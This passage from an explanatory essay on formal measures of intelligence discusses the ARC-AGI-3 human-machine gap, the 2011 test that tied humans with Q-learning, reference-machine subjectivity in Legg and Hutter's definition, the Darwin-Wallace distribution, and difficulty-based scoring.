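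The March results separated people from machines far more clearly than the 2011 test had, but the designers were aiming for that separation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the goal as "easy for humans, hard for AI". In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said that general AI will have arrived when nobody can find problems that people can do and AI cannot. The 2011 test used randomly generated environments that nobody had selected to suit people. A designer who kept only tasks that machines solve and people fail, such as multiplying long numbers in seconds, could produce an equally large gap in the machines' favor.

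The games' visual form may also have helped people, as Legg and Hutter's remark about the brain and the senses would suggest. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild five of the public games as short strings of text. In these versions, people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. Some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, so the copies were not exact, and the result is only weak evidence that the pictures accounted for the human lead.

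The March gap showed a real weakness. The models of the time could not work out an unfamiliar game efficiently under the standard conditions, while most people could at least make progress. But the gap was a poor guide to how far apart people and models were in general, because the scoring rule exaggerates differences. An agent that completes every level using five times as many actions as a human scores only 4%, and it would score 100% if it became five times as efficient.

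The rise in scores also doesn't show by itself how general the improvement was. The test games are hidden and deliberately different from the public ones, so models did learn to solve games they had never seen. But preparation for this type of game can also raise a score. The foundation suspects that this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code correctly in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. A system that the research group Tufa Labs entered in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, close to what the best general models achieved on the standard setup.

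The foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will focus on tasks that require new ideas, where the designers still expect people to have an advantage.

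## What the result implies for formal measures of intelligence

### The assumed ranking

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues assumed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, though they had not measured this. They therefore blamed the tie on the test, which they judged not general enough.

The researchers rejected a measurement because it contradicted what they already believed. Scientists often check new instruments this way, though it looks circular. If a thermometer gives the same reading in ice and in boiling water, they conclude that the thermometer is faulty. The researchers' belief also had support from outside the test, since the participants did research and teaching for a living, while Q-learning had to start from nothing on every new map.

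But if researchers accept a test only when it scores people above machines, the test can't provide evidence about whether people are more intelligent than machines, a question Legg and Hutter had left to experiment.

The scores may also have been right, and people may be no better than Q-learning at working out, within 20 to 80 moves, how two symbols travel around an arbitrary map. People could still be far more intelligent overall, just as they are far more intelligent than a pocket calculator that beats them at arithmetic. The test would then have measured a narrow skill correctly, and calling that skill intelligence would be the mistake. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo came close to this view in 2013. They thought the prototype could still count as universal, because any kind of subject could take it, but that it did not measure intelligence properly.

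Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggested also testing children, other apes and stronger algorithms such as MC-AIXI. If the test had ranked adults above children and MC-AIXI above Q-learning, the tie between people and Q-learning would have been harder to dismiss as a fault in the test.

### The weight of simple environments

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues acknowledged that the test made many simplifications, but they suspected that its distribution of environments was the main reason humans and Q-learning scored alike. They argued that the universal distribution favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction practically impossible, even in environments of high Kolmogorov complexity. They wanted more weight on environments that reward social ability and knowledge built up over time. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later added that the environments had no noise and that the test did not adapt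 to the subject.

A companion paper from the same conference, *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011), points out that a very simple program can beat the smartest person at many simple tasks. A measure that puts most of its weight on such tasks may therefore rank the program above the person.

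For example, suppose there is one environment at each complexity level k, with a weight of 2^(−k). The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and add up to 1. A specialist scores 1 on levels 1 to 3 and 0 on all the others, so its total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. A generalist scores 0.8 on every level, for a total of 0.8. The specialist wins although it fails everywhere above level 3. With equal weights over the first ten levels, the order reverses:

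| Agent | Weights of 2^(−k) | Equal weights, ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist: 1 on levels 1–3, 0 above | 0.875 | 0.3 |
| Generalist: 0.8 on every level | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The example exaggerates the problem, because a real programming language has many programs of each length and the longer ones carry more weight in total. In the sample that Legg and Veness drew for AIQ, more than 60% of the usable programs had over ten symbols.

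Equal weights also fail when applied to every possible environment. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state. If all environments with the same number of states count equally, every agent gets the same score, because the past then gives no information about the future. A useful measure has to favour environments with some regularity. Giving each level equal weight, as in the example, can still do this, because higher levels contain more environments, so each one counts for less.

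Hibbard had another doubt about Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor. The principle favors short answers, but the programs in their formula are the questions an agent faces. Longer programs are harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, but welcomes the idea of judging an agent's decisions in a wide range of environments.

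Weighting by 2^(−K) doesn't explain the 2011 scores very well, because the test didn't use it to compute its total. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe a general procedure in which each extra cell halves a map's probability, which would have given the 3-cell map about half the total weight and the 9-cell map less than 1%. But the test used each size from 3 to 9 cells once. The gap between people and Q-learning also didn't change significantly with size, so there is no sign that weighting the sizes differently would have separated their scores.

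The complaint that the patterns were too simple is stronger. Under the stopping rule for 9 cells, about 30% of patterns would have had three actions or fewer, and people might have outscored Q-learning on longer ones. Complexity and reward were more strongly correlated for Q-learning than for people, which is weak evidence for this.

The simplified agents Good and Evil could not react to anything, so the 2011 experiment did not test whether a universal distribution would produce responsive agents too rarely for social interaction.

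### What it says about Legg and Hutter's definition

Legg and Veness replied that the 2011 test strayed too far from the universal intelligence measure. Its environments came from a small generator of random maps and patterns, not from a universal machine that can run any program. They suspected that people failed to beat Q-learning because algorithms handle simple random patterns well compared with people.

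They are right about the sampling, since the 2011 paper says that it did not use a Turing-complete generator. Their explanation of the scores is plausible but untested. It has some support, because people found some of the patterns in the most complex exercises very difficult. But Q-learning was not ideal for the task either, since its table does not keep track of the pattern.

The definition also counts reward over an endless interaction, while the test's exercises ended after at most 80 steps. In addition, the test compared an algorithm that had no prior experience with adults who had decades of it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) argues that one should compare a learning algorithm with another learning algorithm, or give both the same data before comparing what they have learned. Much of the adults' experience was probably useless on maps with random connections, but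 the difference makes the scores hard to interpret as a comparison of learning ability.

The result therefore provides little evidence for or against Legg and Hutter's definition. It shows that a test can be based on formal principles, have no obvious bias towards one species and still fail to score people above a simple algorithm. There is also little reason to expect a closer approximation of the definition to favour people, because Legg and Veness could not make sense of many of their own longer environments.

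### The choice of reference machine

A separate objection to the definition, which doesn't rely on any experiment, is that agents' scores, and even their ranking, depend on the reference machine. If changing the machine adds only ten bits to an environment's complexity, that environment's weight in the score falls by a factor of about a thousand.

Hibbard proved that a suitable machine can make almost the entire score depend on a single environment. Take chess against a fixed computer opponent, and build a machine that works as follows:

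1. The one-bit program 1 runs the chess environment.
2. Any program that starts with one to ten 0s and then a 1 never finishes.
3. A program that starts with eleven 0s runs the rest of its code on an ordinary universal machine.

This machine can still run every environment, so it counts as universal. But chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together weigh less than 1/1,000. Deep Blue would score about 0.5 if it won every game, while an agent that always lost at chess but did perfectly in every other environment would score less than 0.001.

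Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even AIXI, the agent that is supposed to have the highest possible score, can score near the bottom. AIXI predicts its surroundings with its own reference machine, which stays the same when AIXI is scored on a different one. Whatever AIXI's first action is, some environment gives no reward after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. If the scoring machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

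Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to create, is "entirely subjective".

The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction, because a predictor with bad initial assumptions still sees what happens next and can correct itself after a limited number of errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" AIXI that starts out almost certain that leaving a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. It keeps to the routine as long as the reward is tolerable, so it never discovers that the belief is false. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that no theorem can limit the machine's effect on AIXI in the way that one can for prediction.

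Defenders of the measure reply that nobody has to choose a perverse reference machine. Legg and Veness accepted that bad ones exist, but expected a simple and natural one to give sensible results. BF was the first and only language they tried, and small changes to it did not alter the results much. They called this one data point. It is encouraging for comparisons between learning algorithms, but it doesn't show that tests based on different natural machines would give people similar scores. Legg and Veness noted that a machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would give more weight to logical rules. Hibbard recommended an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world.

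The reply would be stronger if someone could define "natural". Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a stable ranking of machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such ranking exists. One could instead require a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one, but the standard would still have to be chosen.

Requiring short translators between machines doesn't rule out all the bad ones. Programs for the ordinary machine need only 7 extra bits to run on a dogmatic machine, under which an agent faces a threat unless its routine earns less than 1% of the maximum reward. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) slightly narrows the search for a good machine. If some class of machines is especially good for prediction, it can't contain a machine for every possible set of weights.

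The generator of maps and patterns in the 2011 test played the role of a reference machine, although the test had none in the strict sense. Another generator might have given a different ranking. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues recognised that any choice of environments introduces some bias.

### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues proposed to fill the environments with agents that have survived earlier rounds. They called the result the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after the two founders of the theory of natural selection. It works as follows:

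1. Draw a world and a group of agents at random, with simple ones most likely.
2. Let the agents act, and track each one's average reward R, between −1 and 1.
3. After each step, remove each agent with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, and replace those removed with new ones.
4. Now and then, replace the world but keep the agents.

The constants δ and ε set how harsh the selection is. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent that averages −1 has an 11% chance of removal at each step, one that averages 0 has a 6% chance, and one that averages 1 has a 1% chance. Over the rounds, agents that can cope with other capable agents become more common. Replacing the world prevents agents from surviving just by specialising in one world.

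The proposal rests on the view that intelligence evolved through interaction with other living beings, which a universal distribution would almost never generate. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also cite evidence that chimpanzees and human children deal about equally well with space, quantities and causes, but that the children are better at social problems. If researchers add social tasks because people excel at them, the test is again open to the charge of circularity, since a human lead will partly result from that choice. The argument from evolution is a better reason to add them because it does not depend on how people rank.

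Nobody can compute the distribution exactly, and even simplified versions would take an impractical amount of computation. One also has to choose the number of agents, the number of rounds, the removal rate and the replacement rate, plus a reference machine for the worlds and another for the agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that some reference machine would give roughly the same distribution directly, through the usual weights of 2^(−K), so the proposal is still a way of choosing a reference machine.

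For practical use, they suggested a series of tests in which agents that pass one level become part of the environments at the next. A subject's score would then depend on which other agents it meets. They acknowledged that a highly intelligent agent might do worse than a less intelligent one at a low level, and relied on later rounds to correct this.

### Scoring by difficulty

One can avoid weights by scoring a subject on the highest level at which it does significantly better than chance. In the earlier example, the specialist would score 3, and the generalist would reach level 10 or beyond. The anytime test uses a similar idea when it adjusts the complexity to the subject.

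This would probably not have fixed the 2011 test. People and Q-learning both still averaged 0.2 to 0.3 on the largest maps, so both might have reached the top level. The test would also have needed harder exercises, and enough exercises at each level to distinguish skill from luck.

The levels should reflect difficulty, which is not the same as the complexity of the environment. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable solution, including the steps spent trying and checking candidates. A general search for a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps takes up to about 2^ℓ × t steps. This gives a difficulty of ℓ + log₂ t bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of search steps. If the shortest good solution has 10 bits and runs for 1,024 steps, the search takes about a million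 steps and the difficulty is 20 bits.

Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable, and program length still depends on the choice of reference machine. Reporting only the highest level reached can also hide failures on easier tasks. Plotting success against difficulty would reveal those failures, but it takes more testing.

### Universal psychometrics

The 2011 paper ended by suggesting a new discipline, universal psychometrics, to study cognitive abilities across people, other animals and machines. Later work added groups and hybrids, such as a person with a computer. Researchers would first define a task in computational terms, then design an interface for each kind of subject.

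One example is choosing the smaller of two quantities, which a dolphin named Talon learned to do by picking the panel with fewer dots. Researchers have studied judgments of quantity in animals from salamanders to elephants. Hernández-Orallo notes that a program with image recognition and simple counting could do the task perfectly. A perfect score therefore means something different for a program written for the task than for an animal that had to learn it. To measure learning, researchers need repeated trials that vary enough to prevent memorisation, and they need to know what the subject could do beforehand. Measuring learning this way requires much more evidence than one average over seven exercises, and the results may not combine into a single score.

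### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Hernández-Orallo now prefers to measure difficulty with a language model as the reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) argues that difficulty levels based on the results of people or current AI systems are circular or soon out of date. In his new version of the C-test, the test-taker must continue a sequence such as H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the chemical elements. To measure the difficulty, a small language model receives the sequence and a hint, such as "chemical elements". The difficulty is the number of bits needed to specify the shortest hint that leads the model to the correct answer, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes to get there. A hint takes few bits if the model assigns its wording a high probability after processing the sequence.

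Of 151 generated sequences, 51 passed every check with the main reference model, Qwen3-14B. Twelve language models then took the test, and their success rates fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The measure works well for comparing language models, but no people took the test, so it leaves the 2011 question open. The results also still depend on the reference model. With a smaller model from the same family, only 32 sequences passed, and the assigned difficulties were generally higher.

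Hernández-Orallo still objects that simple, uninteresting environments dominate Legg and Hutter's measure. For interactive tests, he would measure the complexity of an acceptable solution instead of the complexity of the environment.

Hutter's recent position is more cautious than the original definition. He and Legg co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which uses their measure as a theoretical foundation but says this use is "not literal". The paper defines human-level AI by what the median person can do on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues also grant that performance averaged over all computable worlds may not be what matters for useful AI, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad choice of initial weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

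Genewein and colleagues suggest a possible remedy: collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it. This is closer to the approach of Hernández-Orallo, who uses models trained on human text as reference machines. He acknowledges that his test favours English and Western culture. Such measures fit the world people live in better than random patterns do, but they are less neutral between species than Legg and Hutter intended their definition to be.
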